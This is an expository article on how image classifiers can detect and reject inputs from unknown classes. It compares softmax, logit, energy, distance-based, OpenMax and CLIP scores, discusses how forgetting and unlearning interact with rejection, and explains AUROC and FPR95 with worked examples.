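# Recognising unknown inputs in image classifiers, and how forgetting can damage it

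## What a classifier should do with an image from outside its classes

An image classifier is a program that gives each picture a label from a fixed list of classes. Engineers train a neural network on labelled examples and usually test it on new pictures of the same classes, but in use it can receive pictures that belong to none of them. For example, a classifier of ten animals running behind a roadside wildlife camera will eventually receive a picture of a bus. It should reject the picture or pass it to a person, but a standard classifier returns the name of an animal, sometimes with a high probability.

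The ten animals are the *known classes*, the ones the classifier is currently meant to name. All other classes are *unknown*, whether buses or an eleventh animal. The classifier's owners may later remove some of its training data or teach it new classes, and either change can affect how well it rejects images from unknown classes.

### From pixels to probabilities

The network first turns the pixels into a long list of numbers, the *features*. The word usually means the vector that the network computes just before its final classification layer. That last layer multiplies the features by learned weights and produces one raw number per class, the *logit*. A function called softmax then converts the ten logits $z_1, \dots, z_{10}$ into probabilities:

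$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{10} e^{z_j}}$$

The ten values always add up to 1, whatever the picture shows. The classifier then takes the class with the largest value as its label, so it cannot choose a class outside the list (Sun and Dong, 2023, *A Survey on Open-Set Image Recognition*). Suppose the bus produces a logit of 4 for "horse", 1 for "cow" and 0 for each of the other eight animals. Softmax gives the horse 84%, the cow 4% and the rest about 1.5% each. The 84% means only that "horse" fits better than the nine alternatives. Subtracting 3 from every logit would leave the probabilities unchanged, although the evidence for every animal would have dropped. The winning animal can never get less than 10%, which is what each animal gets when all ten logits are equal.

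Bendale and Boult (2016), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, found that only a small fraction of unknown inputs spread their probability thinly enough across the classes for a minimum on the largest value to catch them. In one of their examples, a network trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, gave the hammerhead label a softmax probability of 0.57 for a real hammerhead shark, 0.25 for a fish of an unknown class, and 0.98 for a "fooling" image constructed to excite the hammerhead output. A minimum of 0.5 would accept the shark and reject the unknown fish, but any minimum low enough to accept the shark would also accept the fooling image.

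Ordinary photographs can cause the same trouble as contrived fooling images. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, attribute this to training, which rewards a network only for features that separate the known classes. A network that separates cats from dogs may confidently label an airplane as one or the other if the airplane shares the features that distinguish them. The paper concludes that using such a classifier to detect unknown inputs is fundamentally misconceived and has no simple fix.

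Their argument rules out a guarantee, but rejection can still work most of the time. In *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, Wang, Vaze and Han (2024) trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and tested it against six other image collections. A random known image had a higher maximum softmax probability than a random unknown one about 93% of the time. This figure depends only on ranking, so it is compatible with Bendale and Boult's finding. An unknown image can receive a high probability and still rank below most known images.

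An eleventh output for "none of these" can help the classifier recognise images from outside its ten classes. In *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition*, van den Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues (2026) trained networks with one extra output for sample images from outside the known classes. They report that this simple design beat the more elaborate training methods they compared it with, on both small and large datasets. The design depends on having suitable outside images to train on, and Bendale and Boult object that nobody can collect examples of everything that is not one of the ten animals. Li and colleagues regard such a class as another intervention that misses the underlying problem.

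### Two names for a shared problem

Two research fields address images from outside a classifier's classes. *Open-set recognition* means classifying images of known classes correctly while rejecting images of unknown classes. *Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection* means deciding whether an input comes from a different distribution than the training data. For image classifiers, this is mainly a matter of deciding whether the image shows an unknown class. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) argue in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* that the two fields solve the same problem when a classifier has several classes, because OOD detection must also leave the classifier able to name known classes correctly.

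Open-set recognition and OOD detection differ largely by custom. Open-set researchers tend to split one dataset by class, for example by training on six of the ten handwritten digits in MNIST and using the other four as unknowns. OOD researchers more often train on the whole of one dataset and draw the unknown images from another. Open-set evaluation also checks the class assigned to each accepted image, while OOD evaluation often checks only the decision between known and unknown. Yang and colleagues add that open-set recognition discourages training on extra outside images, but van den Bergh and colleagues use such images in open-set systems and trace the practice back to the earliest work. Wang and colleagues ran methods from both fields on both kinds of benchmark and found that a method that does well on one is likely to do well on the other.

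The broader wording of OOD detection also covers known classes seen under changed conditions. A fox in fog differs from the foxes in the training set, but a good classifier should still label it a fox. Researchers call this *covariate shift* (the conditions change but the correct label does not), and they call the arrival of new classes *semantic shift*. Wang and colleagues illustrate both with a car's vision system trained to recognise cars by day. The system should flag a bicycle because it is a new concept. At night the objects are familiar, but the system may recognise them less well. To study changed conditions separately from new classes, Wang and colleagues use ImageNet-C, which adds noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortion to ImageNet photographs.

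Covariate shift, where images of known classes look different from the training images, makes rejection harder because images of new classes look different too. A detector that reacts to anything unusual may reject a foggy photo of a fox, which is a known class, along with a photo of a bus, which is not. *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy* (Li and Shelhamer, 2026) tested methods that keep updating a classifier during use, on streams that mixed corrupted images of known classes with images of unknown ones. The methods struggled to do well on both. Caution is still better in some settings. Yang and colleagues mention medical image classification, where users may want a system to refuse any image that departs from its training conditions, even one of a known class.

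Unknown images also differ in how closely they resemble the known classes. Those that resemble them are called *near OOD*, as a wolf would be if "dog" were one of the ten animals. Those that plainly differ, such as the bus, are *far OOD*. A detector can do little better than guessing on near cases. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The network had not needed to learn features that distinguish dogs from cats, and the two overlapped heavily in the feature space. A detection score based on distances between features ranked a random known image above a random dog only 53.7% of the time, where guessing gives 50%.

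### The accept-or-reject rule

Practical systems in both fields end in the same simple rule. For each image the system computes a candidate label $k^*$, normally the class with the largest logit, and a *detection score* $\gamma^*$, a number that should be higher for images that look known. The maximum softmax probability is one such score among many. In the form that van den Bergh and colleagues give, with a threshold $\theta$ that the operator chooses, the output is

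$$G(\theta) = \begin{cases} k^* & \text{if } \gamma^* \ge \theta \\ \text{unknown} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Most detection scores leave $k^*$ alone. Adding one to an existing classifier therefore changes no labels; it only decides which labels the system releases.

The rule can wrongly accept an unknown image or reject a known one. In a hypothetical case of the first error, a driving system that has never seen a horse-drawn cart scores it above the threshold, labels it "car" and plans for a car's speed and braking. In a hypothetical case of the second, a skin-lesion classifier withholds the label "melanoma" from an unusually lit photograph of a melanoma, and the patient has to wait for a specialist to look at it. Raising the threshold makes the first error less likely and the second more likely, and lowering it does the reverse. Neither adjustment helps when the classifier confuses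 two known classes, such as when it gives an image of a cow a high score and labels it "horse".

### From half-spaces to deep networks

The formal study of the problem goes back to 2013 and Scheirer, de Rezende Rocha and colleagues, in *Toward Open Set Recognition*. They had in mind tasks like that of a biologist who wants to find one species of fish in pictures that may contain anything at all. To express how far a task departs from the closed setting, they defined its *openness*:

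$$\text{openness} = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{2 \times |\text{training classes}|}{|\text{testing classes}| + |\text{target classes}|}}$$

The target classes are the ones the system must identify. For the ten-animal classifier, a test with only the ten animals has an openness of 0%. Adding ten unknown classes raises the openness to 18%, and a test with a thousand classes in total has an openness of 86%.

Their main idea concerns the region far from any training example, which they call open space. The classifiers they studied were support vector machines, an older type that, in its linear form, separates classes with a flat boundary. Such a machine, trained to tell dogs from frogs and birds, labels everything on one side of the boundary "dog", however far it lies from any dog in the training set. A raccoon that falls on that side becomes a dog. Scheirer and colleagues measured the fault as *open space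 risk*. Let $f(x)$ be 1 where the machine recognises the class and 0 elsewhere, let $O$ be the open space, and let $S_o$ be a large ball that contains both $O$ and the positive training examples. Then

$$R_O(f) = \frac{\int_O f(x)\,dx}{\int_{S_o} f(x)\,dx}$$

is the share of the "dog" territory that lies far from any dog in the training data. Open-set recognition, on their definition, means minimising $R_O(f) + \lambda_r R_E(f)$, where $R_E$ is the error on the training data and $\lambda_r$ sets the balance between the two. Their own method added a second flat boundary behind the dogs, which cut the half-space down to a slab.

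The definition did not specify how to measure distance or in what space. Bendale and Boult proposed measuring it using a deep network's internal responses rather than raw pixels. Their replacement for softmax, OpenMax, compares an image's responses with the average pattern for each likely class and assigns some probability to "unknown" when the responses are far from those averages.

A softmax classifier has much the same weakness as the flat boundary. If the features of the bus are doubled, its logits also double, from 4, 1 and 0 to 8, 2 and 0, ignoring any constant terms in the last layer. The probability of "horse" rises from 84% to more than 99%, although the image has moved further into open space. In practice, this weakness often does little harm because unknown images tend to produce features of smaller magnitude than known ones. Wang and colleagues observed this tendency, and scores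 that respond to magnitude performed best across their benchmarks. The softmax formula does not guarantee the tendency, so a change in training could disrupt it.

Current work, including that of van den Bergh and colleagues, generally divides an open-set system into the training that shapes the features and a later procedure that computes the label and the detection score. This division is convenient because the procedure is easy to add to a finished classifier. But if the training leaves known and unknown images overlapping in feature space, no later procedure that works from those features can separate them.

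### Two kinds of forgetting

A classifier's training data usually changes over time, and some changes involve forgetting. *A Comprehensive Survey of Forgetting in Deep Learning Beyond Continual Learning* (2023) distinguishes harmful forgetting, where a model loses knowledge its users want it to keep, from beneficial forgetting, where the loss is intended.

*Catastrophic forgetting*, the harmful kind, is the unintended loss of earlier learning when a network is trained on new data. Suppose the owners of the animal classifier continue its training on vehicle pictures alone so that it can name five vehicles as well. Each step adjusts the weights to reduce errors on vehicles, and probably moves them away from the values that worked for animals. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) recounts that researchers in the 1980s expected the damage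 to be mild because they thought many small adjustments would mostly cancel out. Experiments by McCloskey and Cohen in 1989 and by Ratcliff in 1990 showed drastic losses after even a little new training. The same network can learn both tasks when the examples alternate, so the losses are not due to a lack of capacity. Many companies avoid the problem by periodically retraining from scratch on all their data, which is expensive.

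*Machine unlearning* means deliberately changing a trained model so that it behaves as if chosen training data had never been used. The data to remove are called the *forget set*, and the rest are the *retain set*. *"Forgetting" in Machine Learning and Beyond*, a 2024 survey, lists privacy requirements, correcting biases and updating a model's knowledge among the reasons for removal. For example, a person may ask a company to delete their photographs, or a model's owner may discover a batch of wrong labels or retire a class because a product has left the market.

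The surest way to unlearn is to train a new model, called the *retrained reference*, from scratch to full convergence on the retain set alone. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) describes this approach as simple in concept but requiring too much computation to be practical, so researchers look for quicker methods that edit the existing model. The retrained reference is the standard against which these methods are compared. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025), for instance, defines the goal of removing a class as producing a model that behaves as if it had trained only on the retained data.

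How forgetting affects rejection depends on what the forget set contains. Forgetting one person's pictures of several animals leaves the known classes unchanged, but if the set holds every picture of a horse and the owners retire that class, horses become an unknown class. *Don't Break the Boundary* (2026) sets three aims for unlearning in a system that must also detect unknown images: the forgotten class should become out-of-distribution (OOD), the retained classes should stay compact in feature space, and the system should still detect other unknown images. Deleting the "horse" output alone does not achieve the first aim, because softmax then divides 100% among the remaining nine animals and the classifier may label a horse as a cow. The system rejects the horse image only if its detection score falls below the threshold.

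A classifier should still recognise the classes it has lost through catastrophic forgetting. If it gets worse at recognising horses while learning vehicles, rejecting a horse as unknown is an error. The same rejection would be correct if the horse class had been deliberately removed.

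## Choosing a score that separates known from unknown images

Engineers can compute a detection score from a network's probabilities, its logits or its features, and some scores also need data saved from training. In the formulas below, $K$ is the number of known classes, and $z_1, \dots, z_K$ are their logits.

### Probabilities and logits

The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability:

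$$\gamma_{\text{prob}} = \max_k \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Using a classifier's top probability as the score takes one pass of the image through the network and no training data. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed it as a starting point. A classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average top probability of 91%, but a randomly chosen digit still scored higher than a randomly chosen noise image 90% of the time. With a CIFAR-10 classifier, a randomly chosen CIFAR-10 image scored higher than a randomly chosen photograph of a scene 95% of the time. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still described the score as a general-purpose baseline that is hard to surpass.

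Two other scores skip the division that turns logits into probabilities. The *maximum logit* is the largest raw output, and the *energy score* is the logarithm of the summed exponentials (the "log-sum-exp"):

$$\gamma_{\text{logit}} = \max_k z_k \qquad\qquad \gamma_{\text{energy}} = \log \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}$$

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) proposed the energy score in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*. For an image with logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$, the score is $\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k}$. They define energy as the negative of this score, so known images have low energy. The score exceeds the largest logit by at most $\log K$, which is about 2.3 for ten classes, so the energy score and the largest logit often rank images similarly.

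Suppose a classifier with three classes receives two images, A and B:

| | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | (6, 1, 0) | (3, −2, −3) |
| Sum of exponentials | 403.4 + 2.7 + 1 = 407.1 | 20.09 + 0.14 + 0.05 = 20.27 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 403.4 / 407.1 = 0.991 | 20.09 / 20.27 = 0.991 |
| Maximum logit | 6 | 3 |
| Energy score | 6.01 | 3.01 |

Each logit of image B is 3 lower than the matching logit of image A. That makes all of B's exponentials smaller by the same factor, about 20, and the factor cancels in the division. Softmax keeps the gaps between the logits and discards their common level. Taking logarithms shows how the three scores fit together:

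$$\log \gamma_{\text{prob}} = \gamma_{\text{logit}} - \gamma_{\text{energy}}$$

For both images the difference is −0.009. Known images tend to have both a higher maximum logit and a higher energy score, so subtracting one from the other cancels part of this shared increase. Liu and colleagues found a real pair much like A and B. A CIFAR-10 photograph and a photograph of a house number, which was unknown to the network, had top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but their energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11.

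The common level of the logits helps only if it differs between known and unknown images. Ordinary training does not ensure this, because the loss depends only on the probabilities. Liu and colleagues argue that the energy score is nevertheless aligned with the probability density of the inputs, because training raises the score for known images. Training does tend to raise it. For example, if a step moves the logits from (0, 0, 0) to (2, −1, −1), the energy score rises from 1.10 to 2.10 while the average logit stays at zero. But the link to density is only a tendency, because a network could add a different constant to each image's logits without changing the loss.

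*Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that known and unknown images often have a similar average logit, but unknown images tend to have a lower maximum and higher values elsewhere. Softmax ignores the average logit, so where the averages are similar, it loses little information that would help separate the two groups.

In the tests that Liu, Wang and colleagues (2020) report in *energy ood*, the energy score helped most when they set each score's threshold to accept 95% of known images. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the share of unknown images wrongly accepted at that threshold (FPR95) averaged 51% with softmax and 33% with energy across six collections. AUROC, the chance that a random known image outranks a random unknown one, rose on average only from 90.9% to 91.9%, and it fell on two of the six collections. On CIFAR-100, which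 has a hundred classes, FPR95 fell from 80% to 74%, according to the figures they published with their code.

Softmax can also give a low score to a familiar image when several known classes look alike. Suppose two of three classes are similar breeds of terrier, and a photograph of a terrier produces the logits (8, 8, 0). Its top probability is only 0.50, because the two breeds split the probability between them. Softmax therefore ranks it far below image B, while the maximum logit ranks it above B, by 8 to 3. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) proposed the maximum logit for this reason in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*. On CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are fairly distinct, it raised AUROC only from 90.1% to 90.2%. AUROC rose from 85.2% to 87.2% with ImageNet's thousand classes, and from 76.0% to 85.8% with the 365 kinds of scene in Places365. These averages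 include tests on artificial noise and blobs. On photographs of scene types missing from Places365, a harder and more realistic test, AUROC rose only from 61% to 64%.

The maximum logit also suits classifiers that can give one picture several labels, such as "dog" and "sofa". These classifiers make a separate yes-or-no prediction for each label, so their outputs need not add up to 100%. When Hendrycks and colleagues applied a softmax to such a classifier, AUROC fell by almost 20 points.

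### Distances in feature space

A network may compute 512 features for an image and reduce them to ten logits. Images with quite different features can therefore have the same logits. Distance-based scores use the features directly to measure how far an image is from the training examples.

The *Mahalanobis distance* measures how far an image lies from the centre of a class, relative to how much the training images vary in that direction. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, applied it to the features of a finished classifier. Let $f(x)$ be the feature vector of image $x$. One pass over the $N$ labelled training images, $N_c$ of them in class $c$, gives a mean for each class and a single covariance matrix that all the classes share:

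$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} f(x_i) \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_c \sum_{i:\,y_i=c} (f(x_i)-\mu_c)(f(x_i)-\mu_c)^\top$$

The score of a new image is its negative squared distance to the nearest class mean:

$$\gamma_{\text{Mah}} = \max_c \; -(f(x)-\mu_c)^\top\, \Sigma^{-1} (f(x)-\mu_c)$$

Suppose there are only two features, which are uncorrelated within each class and have variances of 4 and 0.25. An image 2 units from the horse mean along the first feature has a squared distance of $2^2/4 = 1$. An image also 2 units away, but along the second feature, has a squared distance of $2^2/0.25 = 16$. The second image is much more unusual because known images rarely vary that much in the second feature.

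Lee and colleagues added two refinements. One changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the score, then scores the altered image. This separated known from unknown images better in their experiments, but it requires access to the network's gradients. The other computes a distance at several layers and takes a weighted sum, with the weights fitted on validation images. With a CIFAR-10 network and a threshold that accepted 95% of known images, maximum softmax probability rejected 32% of house-number photographs and the plain Mahalanobis score rejected 55%. The Mahalanobis score with both refinements rejected 96%, so the method's reputation depends largely on them.

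The Mahalanobis distance works best if the features of each class form a Gaussian (bell-shaped) cloud and all the clouds have the same shape. Lee and colleagues justify this assumption by pointing out that such clouds lead to the same formula for class probabilities as a softmax classifier. But other kinds of cloud can lead to that formula too, so the features of a softmax classifier need not be Gaussian. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) tested the features of a trained network and found that they were not Gaussian within classes.

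Their alternative drops the assumption about shape. It compares the new image with individual training images, in these steps:

1. Pass the training images through the network and store their feature vectors, each scaled to length 1. These form the feature bank.
2. Compute the feature vector of the new image and scale it in the same way, which gives $u$.
3. Find the $k$-th closest vector in the bank, $u_{(k)}$, and use the negative distance to it as the score:

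$$\gamma_{\text{near}} = -\lVert u - u_{(k)} \rVert$$

A short distance to the $k$-th neighbour means that training images lie densely around the new one. Sun and colleagues prove that a threshold on this distance matches the best possible decision rule based on the estimated density, if unknown images are spread evenly over the regions where known ones are rare. Real unknown images may not be spread this way. In the previous section, for example, the dogs landed among the cats.

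Scaling the feature vectors to length 1 was essential, and FPR95 on ImageNet was about 61 percentage points worse without it. Known images tend to have longer feature vectors than unknown ones, so the unscaled distances between known images can be large. However, scaling also removes the magnitude of the features, which is one of the signals that make the maximum logit and the energy score useful.

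Sun and colleagues compared the methods on the same networks, using five collections of unknown images for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet. The table shows the average FPR95 (lower is better) and average AUROC (higher is better).

| Score | CIFAR-10: FPR95 / AUROC | ImageNet: FPR95 / AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 57.7% / 90.9% | 67.0% / 82.0% |
| Energy | 38.0% / 93.1% | 58.4% / 86.2% |
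| Mahalanobis distance | 37.9% / 86.5% | 87.4% / 55.5% |
| Nearest neighbour | 29.2% / 94.6% | 54.7% / 84.4% |

Results vary widely between collections, which the averages don't show. On CIFAR-10, the Mahalanobis score wrongly accepted 9% of house numbers but 84% of scene photographs from Places365. On ImageNet, the nearest-neighbour score leads only because of a collection of textures, where its FPR95 was 11%, compared with 54% for energy. On the other three collections, its FPR95 averaged 69%, compared with 60% for energy.

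The result changed when Sun and colleagues used better features, from an ImageNet network they also trained with a contrastive loss, which pulls images of the same class together in feature space and pushes different classes apart. With this network, the nearest-neighbour score averaged an FPR95 of 38%, compared with 63% for a Mahalanobis score on features trained the same way. They attribute the Mahalanobis score's weakness on ImageNet to the dataset's many classes and complex data, which make the assumption of Gaussian clouds less plausible.

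The feature bank takes much more space than the class means. ImageNet has about 1.3 million training images, and the network used here computes 2,048 features for each. At four bytes per number, the full bank takes more than 10 gigabytes, while a thousand class means and one covariance matrix take about 25 megabytes. A random 1% of the bank worked just as well, with an FPR95 of 54.3%, and added no measurable time to the 7 milliseconds the network takes per image.

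### OpenMax and an explicit probability of "unknown"

OpenMax, Bendale and Boult's replacement for softmax, also measures distance, but between vectors of logits. For a three-class network, the logit vectors of images A and B from the earlier example lie 5.2 units apart, although softmax gives both images the same probabilities. Unlike the other scores, OpenMax can also change which label the classifier chooses.

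The preparation uses the labelled training images that the network classifies correctly. For each class $j$, it averages their logit vectors to get a typical pattern, $\mu_j$, and measures how far each image lies from that pattern. It then fits a curve to the largest of these distances (Bendale and Boult used the top 20). The curve is a Weibull distribution, a standard model for extreme values, with a shift $\tau_j$, a scale $\lambda_j$ and a shape $\kappa_j$. It gives the probability that a distance $d$ beyond $\tau_j$ is too large for a member of the class:

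$$F_j(d) = 1 - e^{-\left(\frac{d-\tau_j}{\lambda_j}\right)^{\kappa_j}}$$

For a new image, OpenMax ranks the classes by logit and revises the top $\alpha$ of them (ten in the experiments). If class $j$ has rank $i$ and the image lies at distance $d_j$ from its typical pattern, the class keeps a fraction $w_j$ of its logit. The amounts removed add up to a logit for an extra class, number 0, which stands for "unknown":

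$$w_j = 1 - \frac{\alpha - i}{\alpha}\, F_j(d_j) \qquad \hat z_j = w_j z_j \qquad \hat z_0 = \sum_j (1-w_j)\, z_j$$

Classes below the top $\alpha$ keep their full logits. A softmax over all $K+1$ values then gives the final probabilities. The system rejects the image if "unknown" has the highest probability, or if the highest probability falls below a minimum. (The pseudocode in the paper omits the "1 −" at the start of $F_j$. Taken literally, it would penalise images close to the typical pattern, contrary to the paper's own description.)

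The bus from the previous section had a logit of 4 for "horse", 1 for "cow" and 0 for the other eight animals. Suppose it lies so far from the typical horse and the typical cow that $F$ is 1 for both. "Horse" has rank 1 and keeps a tenth of its logit, or 0.4, while "cow" has rank 2 and keeps a fifth, or 0.2. The "unknown" class receives the 4.4 taken from them. After the softmax, "unknown" has a probability of 88%, and the probability of "horse" falls from 84% to less than 2%.

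Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on 50,000 ImageNet photographs, 15,000 photographs of unknown classes and 15,000 fooling images. It handled 3,450 more of the 80,000 images correctly than softmax with its best threshold. That gain includes the fooling images. OpenMax rejects these especially well because their creators raised the logit of a single class without reproducing the usual pattern across related classes. It will probably fail to reject an unknown class that is only a fine variation on a known one, such as another species of shark. Fitting the curve to more than 20 distances made OpenMax reject more unknown images but also more known ones. Choosing these settings requires a sample of unknown images as well as the training data.

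Sun and Dong report that researchers have gradually abandoned scores based on extreme values because they are complicated to calculate. *MetaMax* (Lyu, Gutierrez and Beksi, 2022) simplifies this kind of score by modelling the logits directly, without class means or distances. It performed better than OpenMax in the paper's experiments.

### Clipping features and training on outlier images

Some methods change the features and leave the choice of score open. *ReAct* (2021) describes a small change to a finished network, which limits each feature to a maximum value $c$ before the last layer computes the logits:

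$$\bar f(x) = \min(f(x), c)$$

Unknown images can produce a few very large features, which can raise a logit even when the other features are small. Clipping replaces every feature above a limit $c$ with $c$ itself. Engineers choose $c$ from the features of known images, for example as the value that 90% of those features stay below. If $c$ is 3, the vector (0, 9, 1) becomes (0, 3, 1), while (2, 3, 2) does not change. Any score can then be computed from the clipped features, including the energy score or a distance. In experiments by Sun and colleagues, clipping reduced the FPR95 of the nearest-neighbour score on the contrastive ImageNet network from 38% to 26%. *Solution for OOD-CV Workshop SSB Challenge 2024 (Open-Set Recognition Track)*, a competition entry, also used clipping. The method relies on a particular pattern of feature values, which a different training procedure may not produce.

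Another approach is to train the network on outlier images, which belong to none of the known classes. Outlier Exposure, an established method of this kind, trains the network to spread its probability evenly over the classes when it sees an outlier. Liu and colleagues instead train the energy score itself. They add a penalty to the usual classification loss:

$$L_{\text{energy}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{known}}\big[\max(0,\, a - \gamma_{\text{energy}})^2\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{outlier}}\big[\max(0,\, \gamma_{\text{energy}} - b)^2\big]$$

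Training penalises known images whose energy score is below $a$ and outliers whose score is above a lower value $b$. These penalties constrain the overall level of the logits. The classification loss does not, and neither does Outlier Exposure, since the logits (0, 0, 0) and (5, 5, 5) both give every class the same probability.

Liu and colleagues took their outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a large collection of web images, after removing those that also appear in CIFAR. Ten more passes over the training data lowered the average FPR95 on CIFAR-10 to 3.3%, compared with 8.5% for Outlier Exposure and 33% for the energy score without outlier training. The gains were smaller on CIFAR-100, where FPR95 was 48% with energy training, 55% with a Mahalanobis score that used no outlier images, and 58% with Outlier Exposure. The outliers and most of the test images were varied photographs, so the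 results may not carry over to images such as medical scans, for which suitable outliers are harder to find.

### Models that match images to text

Image-text models let an engineer define the known classes by name. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, was trained on pairs of images and captions. One network turns an image into a vector, another does the same for text, and training brought the vectors of matching pairs close together. To build an animal classifier without training on labelled animal pictures, an engineer writes a phrase for each of the ten classes, such as "a photo of a horse". The cosine similarity $s_k$ between the image vector and the vector of phrase $k$ replaces the logit for class $k$, and the classifier chooses the class with the highest similarity.

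A common detection score for CLIP, maximum concept matching (MCM), applies softmax to the similarities and takes the largest value:

$$\gamma_{\text{MCM}} = \max_k \frac{e^{s_k/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the softmax favours the best match. Suppose a photograph of a horse has a similarity of 0.28 to "horse" and 0.20 to each of the other nine phrases, while a photograph of a bus has 0.21 to its best match and 0.19 to each of the rest. At a temperature of 0.01, the horse scores 0.997 and the bus 0.451. At a temperature of 1, the horse still scores higher, but the gap is tiny, at 0.107 to 0.102.

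*Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* compares MCM with a new score, LogitGap, which is the average gap between the best match $k^*$ and the others:

$$\gamma_{\text{gap}} = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k \neq k^*} (s_{k^*} - s_k)$$

The horse scores 0.08 and the bus 0.02. The paper proves that LogitGap detects unknown images better than MCM when the temperature $\tau$ exceeds $2(K-1)$, where $K$ is the number of classes. This threshold is 18 for ten classes and 1,998 for a thousand. Cosine similarities lie between −1 and 1, so MCM's probabilities are almost equal at such temperatures. The proof does not cover the low temperatures at which softmax strongly favours the best match. Like softmax, LogitGap is also unaffected by the common level, so it gives 5.5 for the logits of both image A and image B.

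With CLIP, "unknown" means absent from the list of names. The model was probably trained on many images of buses, but a bus is still unknown if the list contains only animals. Deleting "a photo of a horse" from the list makes horses unknown without changing the network. As with a deleted output, the system then rejects a horse image only if its score falls below the threshold.

### What the available data and access allow

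All these methods need a sample of known images to set the threshold. Beyond that, their requirements differ:

| Method | Computed from | Kept from the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | Probabilities | Nothing |
| Maximum logit, energy | Logits | Nothing |
| Mahalanobis distance | Features, sometimes from several layers | Class means and a shared covariance matrix |
| Nearest neighbour | Features scaled to length 1 | A bank of feature vectors |
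| OpenMax | Logits | A mean logit vector and three curve parameters per class |
| ReAct with an output score | Clipped features, then logits | One maximum value |
| MCM, LogitGap with CLIP | Similarities between the image and the class names | Nothing, but a list of names is required |

A user who receives only probabilities, for instance from an online service, can use the maximum softmax probability. They can also compute LogitGap, because differences between log probabilities equal differences between logits. They cannot compute the maximum logit or the energy score, because the probabilities determine the logits only up to a constant added to all of them.

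Anyone with access to the logits can compute both the maximum logit and the energy score with almost no extra computation. The evidence favours the maximum logit for long lists of similar classes and for pictures with several labels, and the energy score for a short list of distinct classes. Neither score needs the training data, so both can be used after the owners have deleted it. *Logit Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Djurisic, Liu and Nikolic, 2024) describes a method designed for the same situation, which rescales the logits without any training statistics and leaves the network unchanged.

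If the features and the training images are both available, the nearest-neighbour score is the safer of the two distances, especially on a network with contrastive training. The Mahalanobis distance needs less storage, and adding a class only requires computing one new mean and updating the covariance. Both distances depend on stored values that go out of date when the network changes. OpenMax suits a system that must report a probability for "unknown" alongside the known classes, provided some unknown images are available for choosing the settings.

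In Liu and colleagues' tests, outlier training gave the lowest error rates on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but it requires permission to alter the network and outliers that resemble those the system will meet. CLIP is an option when there are no labelled training images and the class names describe the classes well. If several methods are feasible, they are worth trying on the actual network, because *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) found no single best choice among 21 detectors on 56 differently trained models.

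## Measuring how well unknown images are rejected

To evaluate a detection score, researchers run the classifier on test images of known and unknown classes and condense the results into a few numbers. The usual measures can disagree about the same classifier because they use different parts of those results. Seven images are enough to compute all of them by hand:

| Detection score | Image | Label |
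|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Known | Correct |
| 0.90 | Known | Correct |
| 0.85 | Unknown | – |
| 0.80 | Known | Wrong |
| 0.60 | Known | Correct |
| 0.50 | Unknown | – |
| 0.40 | Unknown | – |

The classifier names three of the four known images correctly, so its *closed-set accuracy* is 75%. This is the share of known images that it names correctly when it rejects nothing.

### AUROC and FPR95

AUROC is the area under the "receiver operating characteristic" curve, which plots the share of known images accepted against the share of unknown images accepted as the threshold moves. The area equals a probability. If $\gamma_k$ is the score of a random known image and $\gamma_u$ that of a random unknown one, then

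$$\text{AUROC} = P(\gamma_k > \gamma_u) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(\gamma_k = \gamma_u)$$

Pairing each of the four known images with each of the three unknown images gives 12 pairs. The known images with scores of 0.95 and 0.90 each outscore all three unknown images, and those with scores of 0.80 and 0.60 each outscore two. AUROC is the fraction of pairs in which the known image scores higher, so here it is 10/12, or 83%. It would still be 83% if the classifier had given all four known images the wrong label, because the formula doesn't use the predicted labels. AUROC also summarises performance across every possible threshold, while a working system uses only one.

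FPR95 is the share of unknown images accepted at a single threshold, set to accept at least 95% of known images. With four known images, that means accepting all four, so the threshold is 0.60, the lowest score among them. One of the three unknown images scores above 0.60, so FPR95 is 1/3. The labels don't affect FPR95 either, but the lowest-scoring known images strongly affect it. If the known image at 0.60 had scored 0.45 instead, FPR95 would have doubled to 2/3, while AUROC would have fallen only from 10/12 to 9/12.

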